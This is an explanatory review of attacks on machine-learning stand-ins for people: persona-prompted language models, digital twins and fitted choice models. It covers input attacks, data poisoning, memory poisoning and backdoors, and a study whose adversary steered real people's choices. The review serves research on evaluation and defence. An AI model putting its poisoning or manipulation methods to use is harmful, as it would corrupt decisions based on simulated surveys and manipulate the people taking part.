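# Attacks on machine-learning models that stand in for people, and whether simulated people can be made to change their stated beliefs

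## Models that stand in for people, and what it means to attack one

A stand-in is a machine-learning model whose output someone uses in place of observed human behaviour. Psychologists fit small models to people's choices in laboratory games and then experiment on the models. Pollsters and market researchers ask a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to fill in a questionnaire as a particular person would. A stand-in costs little, and researchers can ask it any number of questions. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that in autumn 2025 the American pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 AI-generated consumers from the start-up Simile to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Some of this output reaches the public. *It’s kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the news site Axios cited a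 figure on trust in doctors and nurses without at first telling readers that it came from simulated people.

If decisions rely on the output of a model that stands in for people, anyone who can change that output can influence the decisions. An attack on the model is a deliberate attempt to do this. It is hard to tell whether an attack has exposed a fault, because people also change their minds, and a faithful stand-in should change its answers when they would.

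### Kinds of stand-in

The smallest stand-ins are fitted choice models, which predict a person's next choice in a single task. For example, a model might predict which of two coffee stalls someone will visit each morning, given that they tend to go back to the one that last served a good cup. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used a laboratory version of this task, in which people clicked on one of two squares and saw a smiley or a sad face. The model was a recurrent neural network, which has an internal state (a list of numbers) that summarises what has happened so far. On each trial, the network updates this state using the last choice, the reward that followed and whatever is now on the screen, then turns the state into a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network until those probabilities fit what people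 actually did. A model like this can predict clicks very well, but it can't predict people's views on taxes or vaccines.

Language models can handle topics such as taxes and vaccines, to some extent, because they take instructions in words. A researcher writes a persona, which is a description of the person to imitate, and puts the question after it. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example, "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man". A baker could add "Would you pay four dollars for this loaf?" and read the answer. The language model and the persona together make a simulated person. Personas can be much more detailed. *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a test of how well AI systems persuade simulated people, surveys earlier work that used short profiles, whole life stories, stores of remembered experiences and interviews with real individuals.

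A simulated person based on material from one real individual is a digital twin, and researchers can compare its answers with that individual's. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how the American polling organisation built an AI twin for most of the people who had answered each of three surveys. Each twin then answered a synthetic version of the survey its human counterpart had filled in. Comparing each pair let Pew see which groups the model got wrong and on which questions, whereas comparing totals would only have shown that the total was off.

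Fine-tuning, unlike a persona, changes the underlying language model. A developer continues training the model on new data, in this case records of how people behaved, and its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) shift to fit that data. Anthis and colleagues point to a model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on data from 160 experiments with human subjects, and that outperformed existing cognitive models. A researcher might describe a raffle to such a model, including the ticket price and the odds, and ask whether a typical participant would buy a ticket.

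Any of these models can also be used in groups. A political campaign can assemble a focus group of simulated voters, a practice that Karpas (2026) explores with two researchers in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. The polling company Gallup is testing a group it calls an "agent bank". Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, explain that its simulated people come from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel, and that their pooled answers should approximate those of a random sample. If the members of a simulated group answer separately, an attacker who wants to change the overall result has to influence many of them, or the model behind them all, but if they read one another's answers, one planted member may be enough.

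### What an attacker needs

NIST (2025), the American standards agency, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal, the parts of the system the attacker can reach, and the attacker's knowledge of the model. An attacker might want to disable a system or extract private data from it. The goal most relevant to models that stand in for people is an integrity violation, NIST's term for making a model produce the output the attacker prefers. For example, a drug maker might want simulated patients to rate its tablet above a rival's, or a campaign might want simulated voters to say they have already made up their minds.

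An attacker can have access to a model's inputs, such as the wording of a question or a news article it is given, or to its training data. Many simulated people can also be attacked through a stored memory that they consult before they answer. If someone adds the line "the last time I took these tablets I was ill for a week" to that memory, it can affect every later answer that draws on it, long after the conversation in which it was added. The model's parameters stay the same.

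Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker may only be able to send questions and read answers. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Studying white-box attacks is still useful because it tests a system against the worst possible opponent.

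An attack also needs a budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change. Without one, the attacker could rewrite the persona from scratch and get the simulated person to endorse more or less anything, so a success rate reported without a budget means very little. In the two-squares game, Dezfouli and colleagues required their adversary to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not reward the target choice every time. For a simulated person, the limit might be a number of words, messages or planted memories.

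An input attack happens after training has finished. The attacker leaves the model alone and changes what goes into it. (NIST's word is evasion.) *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) did this to networks of the same general family as the fitted choice models above. The method works out, from the network's own equations, how strongly the output depends on each element of the input sequence, and uses that to decide what to alter. In symbols, the attacker solves

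$$\min_{x' \in \mathcal{C}} \; L\big(F(x', \theta),\, y^{*}\big)$$

where $F$ is the model, $\theta$ its fixed parameters, $x'$ the altered input, $\mathcal{C}$ the set of alterations that the budget allows, $y^{*}$ the answer the attacker wants, and $L$ a measure of how far the model's output falls from that answer. An edit to a simulated person's stored memory belongs here too, since the memory is text that a finished model reads.

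In data poisoning the attacker has the same aim but works on what the model learns from. The version that Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, set out has two levels:

$$\min_{X_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; L\big(F(x, \theta'),\, y^{*}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L\big(F(X_p \cup X_c, \theta),\, Y\big)$$

Here $X_p$ is the poisoned data, $X_c$ the clean data and $Y$ the correct outputs listed in the training set. The right-hand part is ordinary training, in which the developer finds the parameters that best fit all the data, poison included. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the poison so that the resulting model gives the wanted answer to $x$. The $x$ has no prime because the eventual question can be innocent. Outsiders can tamper with training data by leaving corrupted material on the web for automated collectors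 to pick up, or by sending samples straight to a service that gathers them. A backdoor is a hybrid attack in which poisoned training data tie a trigger to an output and the attacker later places the trigger in the input.

A stand-in's answers can also swing with no attacker around. Anthis and colleagues note that small variations in a prompt can produce large variations in what a language model puts out. The choice of model can matter as much. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compares two language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, each simulating the same 6,700 people. Among the real respondents, 69% were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. The figure was 70% for the Opus twins and 100% for the GPT twins. (Opus was the more accurate of the two overall, and still missed the human results by 11.4 percentage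 points on average.)

NIST leaves flaws of this sort out of its scheme because no adversary is involved. An attacker may well use the same underlying weakness, but would search for the wording that affects the model most. Trying a handful of reasonable wordings, as a researcher might, only measures how much the model's answers typically vary. A model whose answers typically vary only modestly could still change them a lot under an attacker's search.

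### When a changed answer is an error

Much of the early work on input attacks dealt with images, where a person can look and tell whether the model's answer is right. NIST describes an attack that put black and white stickers on road signs. A driver still sees a stop sign, so a program that labels it a speed limit sign is wrong.

Opinions have no such independent check. A patient who reads that a tablet prevents strokes may well become more willing to take it, and a twin of that patient should then change its answer too. We therefore learn very little about how good a stand-in is by counting its changed answers. We also need a human baseline, which is how much real people change their answers when they get the same input.

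*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of AI persuasion, shows one way to get a baseline. Participants wrote descriptions of themselves, the researchers built a simulated person from each description, and then the participants and their simulated versions each talked to the same persuading language model. (Another language model scored both sets of conversations, so the comparison is only as good as that judge.)

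With a baseline in hand, the excess response is a subtraction:

$$\text{excess response} = \Delta_{\text{model}} - \Delta_{\text{people}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the answer after the input minus the answer before it, with the sign set so that a change in the direction the input pushes is positive. Suppose a pharmacy tests a leaflet by asking, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely people are to take a tablet every day. Real patients go from 50 to 54 on average, and simulated patients go from 50 to 62. The simulated patients moved 12 points and the real ones moved 4, so the excess response is +8. With a second leaflet, real patients go from 50 to 62 and simulated ones from 50 to 54, so the excess response is −8.

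Both results are wrong by the same amount, and both would mislead the pharmacy. It would print the first leaflet expecting three times the effect it will get, and it would probably discard the second leaflet, which was the better one. But only the first result shows excessive pliability. In the second, the model moved too little, so making it harder to move would increase the error.

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, even if they read no leaflet in between, so a careful study also follows a group that gets no message and subtracts that group's change. Averages can also hide differences between people. A human shift of 4 points might mean that one patient in ten moved by 40 and the rest didn't move. If every simulated patient moved by 4, the average excess response would be zero, but the model would be wrong about every patient. Digital twins help because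 each one can be compared with the person it simulates.

Leaving size aside, there are four possible cases, and a researcher who looks only at the model cannot tell all of them apart.

| Model | People | What a study of the model alone would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Move | The message works. True, though the size of the effect may be badly off. |
| Moves | Do not move | The message works. False, and someone may pay for a message that does nothing. |
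| Does not move | Move | The message has no effect. False, and a working message goes in the bin. |
| Does not move | Do not move | The message has no effect. True, possibly by luck. |

Real examples of these mismatches are easy to find. Anthis and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, followed simple instructions such as "you need to trust the other player", while people did not. An experimenter who tested only the model would have wrongly concluded that this instruction makes people more trusting.

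*Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports the opposite failure. Approval of President Trump among American adults fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, but the synthetic samples put it at 46% both times, so anyone relying on them would have reported no change. This comparison is looser than an experiment because people were responding to events rather than a test message, and a model's knowledge stops at a cutoff date.

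Simulated people can also match real people by luck. All of the GPT twins were already dissatisfied with the country, so gloomy news could not raise the share who were dissatisfied. If a gloomy article also failed to move real people, the twins would look accurate, but their answers would have been the same had the article moved people a great deal.

### Movement, likeness and transfer

An experiment on a model that stands in for a person can test whether the model's stated beliefs change, whether the person's would have changed in the same way, and whether an attack developed on the model also works on people. It is easy to answer one of these questions and then cite the result as if it answered another.

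Testing whether a simulated person's stated beliefs change requires only the model, but testing whether they change as a real person's would also requires human data, ideally with beliefs measured during the conversation as well as before and after it. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) scored simulated targets of persuasion on how closely their reported beliefs resembled people's throughout a conversation. Language models with an ordinary prompt scored 64. A purpose-built model that keeps an explicit running estimate of belief scored 81, about the same as the human reference of 80.

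In computer security, transfer usually means building an attack on one model and using it against another. Here, the attack is built on a model and used against people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary on a model fitted to human choices. The adversary steered 76.4% of the model's choices and 70% of people's choices to the target square, compared with 50% for an even split.

An attack that works on a model may not work on people, even if the model responds to ordinary messages much as people do. The attacker searches for the messages that move the model most, and those may be the ones where the model is least like a person. However, a model that overreacts to every message might still rank messages in the right order, and then the best attack on it would also be the best attack on people. The only way to test whether an attack transfers is to try it on people.

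An attack on a simulated person tries to change its stated beliefs, meaning the answers it gives to questions about its opinions. The term deliberately covers only the answers. Anthis and colleagues warn that language models can match human behaviour while working by mechanisms nothing like human ones, so a changed answer is poor evidence that anything resembling a conviction has changed. The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to the people the models are compared with. Survey respondents shade their answers towards what others will approve of, and someone who gives a persuader the answer he wants may not have been persuaded.

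## How simulated people are built, and how closely they match real ones

Simulating a person's answer takes only a language model, a persona and a question. Judging the answer is harder, because studies score simulated people in several ways, and the same answers can be rated excellent on one measure and poor on another.

### From a persona to a survey result

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) print their prompts in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. The prompt for one simulated person, an American-born man in his forties, opens with an instruction to answer a survey question from the persona's point of view. It then gives the year (2017) and the facts about him, laid out as replies to an interviewer. The same format is used for three answers the model has already produced for him: he would not want unmarried couples as neighbours, he feels quite secure these days, and he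 believes in God. The prompt ends with a new question, whether he believes in heaven, and an instruction to reply with only the number of an option.

The model turns this text into a score for each possible reply, and the scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score of option $k$, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice. The software picks an option at random according to these probabilities and records it as the man's answer. An input attack works by shifting the scores.

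A simulated sample can be nearly unanimous just because of the temperature setting. Suppose a baker asks simulated customers whether they would buy rye bread, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "yes" a probability of 80%. If a hundred customers share the same persona, about 80 of them will say yes. At a temperature of 0.5 the number rises to about 94, and close to zero all hundred say yes.

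To get a survey result, the researcher repeats this for many personas and counts the answers. Kumagae and Kaneko put 100 questions to each simulated respondent, which came to 13.33 million queries per model. The researcher can also skip the random draw and read the probabilities directly. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) reports that Nicole Meister and her colleagues at Stanford tried this and found that the probabilities did not look much like the spread of human answers. They got closer by asking the model to simulate 30 people's answers or to state the likely split.

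### What goes into the persona

The simplest persona is a list of demographic facts. Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave a language model such lists, and its answers reproduced broad patterns in American political surveys. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, credit that work with introducing the "silicon sample", and researchers now call the method silicon sampling.

Two people of the same age, sex, region and party can still hold very different views. To capture more of the individual, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. An AI voice interviewer asked them for their life stories and their views on current social issues, and improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts average 6,491 words, and the model simulating a person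 receives that person's whole transcript with every question.

Simulated people can also be built from earlier survey answers. Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, including personality tests, reasoning tests and economic choices. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) build each digital twin by giving the model everything one participant answered, about 128,000 characters of text.

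The alternative to a long persona is fine-tuning. Binz and colleagues built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, on data from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur learned from many participants and does not imitate any one of them, although a researcher can still add a persona to its prompt.

Companies already sell simulated people. Peng and colleagues say that Simile, the start-up that supplied CVS with AI-generated consumers, is based on Park and colleagues' work. They place it among a growing number of synthetic-data firms valued at around a billion dollars. According to Chen and colleagues, product teams use simulated customers to decide which features to build first, and marketers use them to test messages and estimate demand in each market segment. Meister doubts that language models are suited to predicting tastes. She told Miller that someone who dislikes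 self-driving cars probably dislikes other technology too, so a model can infer one opinion from the other, but that knowing a reader likes war books doesn't help predict whether they like mysteries.

### The Columbia study

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, ran the largest of these comparisons with real individuals. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 panel to take part in 19 new studies, then put the same questions to those people's twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. There were 1,784 human participants, many of whom took part in several studies. The team registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job, so that nobody could pick out the flattering ones afterwards.

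The study scores each twin's accuracy by how close its answer came to the person's:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{person's answer} - \text{twin's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If a person answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.5. The study also reports a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. A correlation of 1 means the twins' answers rise exactly in step with the people's, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

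| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629 on accuracy, because a guess on a scale with two ends can only miss by so much, so an accuracy of 0.748 is only a modest improvement. A model with no information about the person covers 28% of the distance from random to perfect. Adding more than 500 of the person's answers gains another 4 percentage points, and the 14 demographic facts alone provide nearly all of that gain.

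Accuracy and correlation can differ, as a small example shows. Four customers rate a loaf from 1 to 7, and a bakery tries three sets of twins.

| | Ratings | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 4, 5, 5, 6 | | |
| Twins that all answer the same | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.917 | 0 (by convention) |
| Twins that differ at random | 5, 4, 6, 5 | 0.833 | 0 |
| Twins in the right order, but too low | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0.667 | 1 |

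The twins that are identical to one another get the highest accuracy, but they can't help a baker decide which customer should get a voucher. With the twins whose ratings are all two points too low, the baker would pick the right customer every time, but might stop making the loaf if he trusted the ratings themselves.

The Columbia twins' answers varied less than people's did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the model's generic answers, given with no personal information, than to the answers of the people they represented. With all answers put on a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 from the generic answer and 0.252 from its own human's.

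Group averages were also off, by 0.352 standard deviations on average. The team estimates that asking about ten real people would give a roughly equally accurate average. The twins also differed systematically from the people they were modeled on. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, more inclined to think people can be trusted, and nearly perfect on factual questions that people often got wrong. Their correlations with people were lower on political outcomes, which is a problem for using them to study political persuasion.

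People tend to stick with whatever option is already selected for them, which is called the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic published experiment but failed to reproduce it in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect leakage, meaning that the model's training text contained the published result. If they are right, a twin can respond to a famous manipulation because the model has learned from descriptions of it, yet not respond to a new one that works on people.

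A weak model does not seem to explain the low correlation. The team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.232.

### Why other studies report better results

Park and colleagues' interviews became well known for a much more encouraging number. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) reports, as the main finding of the paper's first version, that the simulated people matched participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Allowing for people's inconsistency is reasonable, since a simulated person can hardly match someone's answers better than that person does, but the ratio is hard to interpret without a comparison.

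The latest revision of the paper, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, includes a baseline that needs no language model. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers. Simulated people matched 72.8% of participants' answers when built from both interview and survey data, 69.4% with interviews alone, and 60.4% with demographics alone. The baseline, which gives every participant the sample's most common answer to each question, matched 59.3%. Relative to the participants' own consistency, this crude method already scores 75%, and the best simulation scores 92%.

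The gain from 59.3% to 72.8% is still substantial, and larger than any in the Columbia study. The two projects differ in too many ways to say why. Park and colleagues used a newer model and richer personas, and asked standard questions about topics such as politics, religion and family. They removed the questions that overlapped closely with the interview or with one another, but a long interview about someone's life is still more relevant to those topics than to a new experiment on news sharing. The extra data did not help predict participants' choices in economic games played for real money. The average error was 0.29 with interview and survey data and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own retest.

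Peng and colleagues point out that they calculated correlation across participants for each question, whereas Park and colleagues had earlier calculated it across questions for each participant. Nearly everyone rates family as important and disapproves of cheating on taxes. A model that has learned these common answers will correlate well with any one person's answers on Park and colleagues' measure, even if it cannot tell that person from anyone else.

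Experiments call for yet another measure. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked whether GPT-4 could predict how much a message changes people's answers on average. They collected 70 survey experiments, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants, and had the model answer as a sample of Americans who had or had not seen each message. The predicted effect is simply a difference of averages:

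$$\text{effect} = \text{average with the message} - \text{average without it}$$

Across the 476 effects, predictions and real results correlated at 0.85. Miller reports that accuracy was the same for studies published after GPT-4's training, so memory of published results cannot fully explain it.

A correlation of 0.85 here is compatible with 0.20 in the Columbia study because errors about individuals largely cancel in an average. Subtracting one group's average from the other's also removes any bias that affects both groups equally. If simulated patients are all ten points too keen on tablets, with or without the leaflet, the difference between the groups stays the same. Hewitt and colleagues' figure therefore shows that the model can distinguish strong messages from weak ones, but not whether it can distinguish one person from another.

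A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the effects are the right size either. Suppose three messages move real people by 1, 2 and 3 points and simulated people by 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, but the simulated people moved twice as far as the real ones. Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, writes in a commentary on the published version that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice their real size, which means the excess response, as defined earlier, was positive.

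An attacker, though, may need only the right ranking. Bickley notes that the researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such a post might still help someone choose the most damaging one from a set of existing posts.

Predicting which people will respond to something is harder than predicting the average response. *The AI interviewer*, a study of language models as interviewers, reports that Cui and colleagues reran 154 psychology experiments on GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on some other factor. A pharmacy might learn from such a model that a leaflet works, but not whether it works better on young or old people.

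### Does Centaur explain anything?

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, by Binz and colleagues, presents a model called Centaur. There is good evidence that Centaur predicts human cognition, since it did so better than existing cognitive models, but this doesn't settle whether it also captures human cognition.

Anthis and colleagues use the term "alienness" for their worry that a model can match people's behaviour without working as people do. One of their examples is a tiny language model that learned to do clock arithmetic (where 9 plus 5 makes 2) using trigonometry. Its answers were right, but a psychologist who treated it as a theory of how children add would be badly misled. They also observe that what people write online differs from what they do, and they extend this worry to the experimental records used to train Centaur, which cover only part of human behaviour.

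A forecast can be useful without a theory behind it, as long as the new cases resemble the ones where someone has checked the predictions. On such cases, a lottery company could use Centaur to predict which raffle tickets people buy without knowing how it does so. But an attacker's inputs may well not resemble the checked cases, so a model's success at prediction is weaker evidence in the study of attacks than it looks.

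Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the base model for their twins and got worse results than with GPT. They suggest several possible reasons, including the older Llama model that Centaur is built on and the way they formatted the questions, so the result is only weak evidence against Centaur.

### Simple statistics as a rival

Chen and colleagues tested whether language models predict people's survey answers better than a lookup table. They built the table from half of the real respondents to two surveys, recording how people with given demographics answered each question, and used it to predict the other half's answers. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the table got 58.9% of individual answers right. The best of four language models tied with it, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2%. On questions from the World Values Survey, which covered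 63 countries, models that gave a single answer did 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points worse than the table. The larger models also did no better than the table.

This comparison is a little unfair, because the table needs real answers to the question being asked, while simulated people are useful mainly for questions real people haven't answered yet. Peng and colleagues give a better idea of how useful the twins are. They trained a conventional machine-learning program on real answers to each outcome. It needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. Even with 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the twins did poorly partly because the task is hard, since more than 500 answers about a person contain only limited information about what that person will do next.

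The lookup-table result also applies only to personas made of demographics, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Park and colleagues' simulated people, prompted with interviews and surveys, did about as well (72.8%) as a set of decision trees trained on other participants' answers to the same questions (72.6%).

More troublingly, Chen and colleagues also found that political views explained up to 67% of the variation in confidence in banks in the models' answers, compared with about 1.5% among real Americans. A marketing team that used the models to find the most receptive group of customers would have picked the wrong group in at least half of the cases tested. Changing the party in a persona would probably also move a simulated person's answers much further than we would expect from a real person who changed party.

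Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, compared language models with an even simpler program that fills in missing answers by matching the wording of each possible answer to answers the person has already given. The language models outperformed it throughout on a public survey about automated vehicles. On an unpublished survey about light electric vehicles, their advantage disappeared when they had only about 20% of a person's answers. The public survey may have been in the models' training data, which would explain part of the difference between the two surveys.

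Kumagae and Kaneko object that a simulated sample can match the real percentages on each question but combine the answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose half of a town believes in both God and heaven, and the other half in neither. A simulated town where half the people believe only in God and half only in heaven would match the real percentages on both questions, but nobody in it would share both answers with anyone in the real town.

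To detect this, Kumagae and Kaneko treat each respondent's 100 answers as a point, and measure how far each real person is from the nearest simulated one:

$$\text{coverage gap} = \frac{d_{\text{real} \to \text{simulated}}}{d_{\text{real} \to \text{real}}}$$

Each $d$ is the 95th percentile of the distances, so the measure depends mostly on the people the sample represents worst. A second sample of real people scores almost exactly 1. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey. Answers drawn independently from the real percentages, with no attempt to make each person coherent, scored 1.16.

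That method had the advantage of using the real percentages, but some stronger models and fuller prompts came close to it or slightly beat it. No setting beat a statistical method that also accounts for how pairs of answers are related. Adding more simulated people improves the results very slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that size still scored above 1.

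### What holds an answer in place

None of these comparisons involved an attacker, so their implications for attacks are inferred. If a simulated person's answer comes mostly from the base model, the persona adds little that could keep the answer from changing under pressure. A woman who has distrusted doctors for thirty years has memories and reasons to draw on when a leaflet urges her to trust them. Her twin may have one line of text recording that distrust, and the Columbia results suggest that such lines often make only a small difference. Twins built on the same base model might also change their answers together, so one well-chosen sentence could shift a whole sample where real people would have been divided.

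The same dependence could make a simulated person's answers too hard to change. When the base model leans strongly one way, a persona or a message may be too weak to counter it. The model behind the GPT twins in Pew's comparison had such a lean, and all of the twins were dissatisfied with the country.

Park and colleagues found tentative evidence that the persona does matter. Simulated people given only demographics overreacted to the treatments in published experiments. Adding interviews and surveys closed 46% of the gap between their reactions and those of the real participants, though with a wide margin of error (27% to 73%). This is consistent with personal detail making the answers more stable, but the experiments used ordinary treatments, not ones selected to move the model most.

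## Attacks on models of human choice, tested on people

Researchers have tested whether these attacks transfer to people most directly in short computer games. A game produces a complete record of what each player did, which a choice model needs for training. An attacker can change only a few things in the game, such as which click earns a cent. The attacks changed which square people clicked, how often they pressed a key by mistake, and how much they trusted a partner or an AI assistant, but none tried to change players' views on issues such as taxes or vaccines.

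### Building the adversary

Dezfouli and colleagues worked out the method and tried it on three games. They began by fitting a recurrent network to people who were playing normally. For the game with two squares, where the reward is a smiley, they used existing records from 484 players. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\Theta$ to minimise

$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_n}\log \pi^n_t(a^n_t)$$

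where $a^n_t$ is the choice that player $n$ made on trial $t$, and $\pi^n_t(a^n_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to that choice beforehand. If a player clicks left when the network gave left a probability of 0.8, the trial adds 0.22 to the loss. If the network gave left only 0.1, the trial adds 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most.

The networks are very small. Dezfouli and colleagues list ten units for the two-square game, eight for a key-pressing game and three for a game about trust. They chose each size by checking how well the network predicted players left out of its training. (Anyone who could slip false records in among the 484 would corrupt the network at this stage, before any adversary existed.)

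Next, the team froze the network, so that its parameters stayed fixed from then on, and trained a second program, the adversary, to play against it. Before each click, the adversary puts a smiley behind the target square, the other square, both or neither. It earns a point whenever the network picks the target. The adversary is a reinforcement learner, which means that it tries out many placements and gradually shifts towards those that lead to more points. Its goal is

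$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{100}\mathbf{1}(a_t=\text{target})\right]\quad\text{with exactly 25 smileys behind each square}$$

The sum covers the whole game because a smiley affects later clicks as well as the next one, and uses up part of the budget. The game software enforces that budget by blocking a 26th smiley. If a square has six smileys left with six trials to go, the software puts one behind that square on each remaining trial.

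The team could in principle have trained the adversary on people, but training took hundreds of thousands of steps, and people would have been too slow. They used the frozen network instead because it could play as often as necessary. They trained adversaries with 18 combinations of settings, tested each in 2,000 simulated games at nine stages of training, and kept the one that steered the network best.

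Finally, they ran that adversary on new people. At this stage, the network updates its internal state from each person's clicks and smileys but makes no choices itself. The adversary uses that state to place the next smiley. The adversary has white-box access to the network, but the only information it gets from the person is their clicks.

An adversary that responds to the player like this is closed-loop, while an open-loop adversary has no information about what the player does. For example, a café's voucher scheme is open-loop if every loyalty card has the same sequence of vouchers, and closed-loop if the café chooses each voucher based on the customer's last few purchases. The closed-loop café can react when a regular starts visiting less often, but it needs an up-to-date record of every customer and a decent model to interpret it.

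### How to hide a reward

Players can come to prefer one square even though both get 25 smileys, because they only see what was behind the square they clicked. A smiley behind the other square counts towards the budget but has no effect on them.

A Q-learner, a standard simple model of learning from reward, shows how an adversary can use this. The learner keeps a value $Q$ for each square. After each click, it moves the value of the clicked square towards the reward $r$, which is 1 for a smiley and 0 for nothing:

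$$Q \leftarrow Q+\alpha(r-Q),\qquad P(\text{target})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(Q_{\text{target}}-Q_{\text{other}})}}$$

If the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5, the choice sensitivity $\beta$ is 3, and both squares' values start at zero, the learner is equally likely to click either square first. If it clicks the target and gets a smiley, the target's value rises to 0.5, and the probability that it clicks the target again rises to about 82%. If the adversary then puts a smiley behind the other square, the learner has only about an 18% chance of finding it, compared with 50% on the first trial.

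Hiding the smiley still has a drawback, because if the learner clicks the target and gets nothing, the target's value falls to 0.25 and the probability of another target click to 68%. The adversary can avoid this by putting a smiley behind both squares at once. A click on the target then raises its value to 0.75 and the probability of another target click to 90%, and one of the other square's 25 smileys is used up without the learner seeing it.

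Dezfouli and colleagues observed much the same tactics when they trained an adversary on 1,000 simulated Q-learners. In the first half of the game, the adversary gave the target a few smileys and the other square none, which kept the probability of a target click at around 70 to 80%. Towards the end, it used up the other square's smileys when the learner was likely to choose the target, and gave the target more smileys to make up for any the learner found on the other square. The Q-learners chose the target on 73.4% of trials.

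The adversary used different tactics against the network fitted to people. It started by putting a smiley behind the target on every trial, then did so only occasionally, which saved smileys for later and lost it few clicks. When the simulated player strayed to the other square, the adversary briefly put more smileys behind the target. Some simulated players tended to alternate, usually going back to the target on the trial after they had tried the other square and found nothing. The adversary put a smiley behind the other square on those trials, when the player was likely to choose the target.

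The team then recruited 157 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These players clicked the target on 70% of trials and the network clicked it on 76.4%, an excess response of 6.4 points. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new players may have differed from those in the original records. Keeping only the adversary that did best against the network could also have widened the gap.

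The transfer is impressive, but the players had little reason to resist. They got 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each smiley, so missing a few cost them almost nothing. People with more to lose might have checked the other square more often.

### Mistakes and trust

The second game measures how well people can hold back a habit. On each of 350 trials, a player has to press the space bar if they see a "go" signal, such as an orange circle, and do nothing if they see a "no-go" signal, such as a blue triangle. Go signals make up 90% of the trials, so pressing becomes automatic. The adversary could change the order of the signals but not the number of each kind. It was open-loop, meaning it chose the order using only the trial number and a count of the signals so far.

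People who saw the signals in random order made 9.5 errors on average, and the 139 people who got the adversary's order made 11.7, or about 23% more. In the data from 770 people that the team used to fit the network, players were more likely to press by mistake late in the game, so the adversary moved more of the no-go signals towards the end. It couldn't put them all there, because players soon become alert when they get one no-go signal after another.

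An increase of about two errors is small, though the adversary's options were very limited. The true effect may have been somewhat larger, because the team excluded everyone who made 32 or more errors. If the adversary's order pushed some players past that limit, their errors weren't counted.

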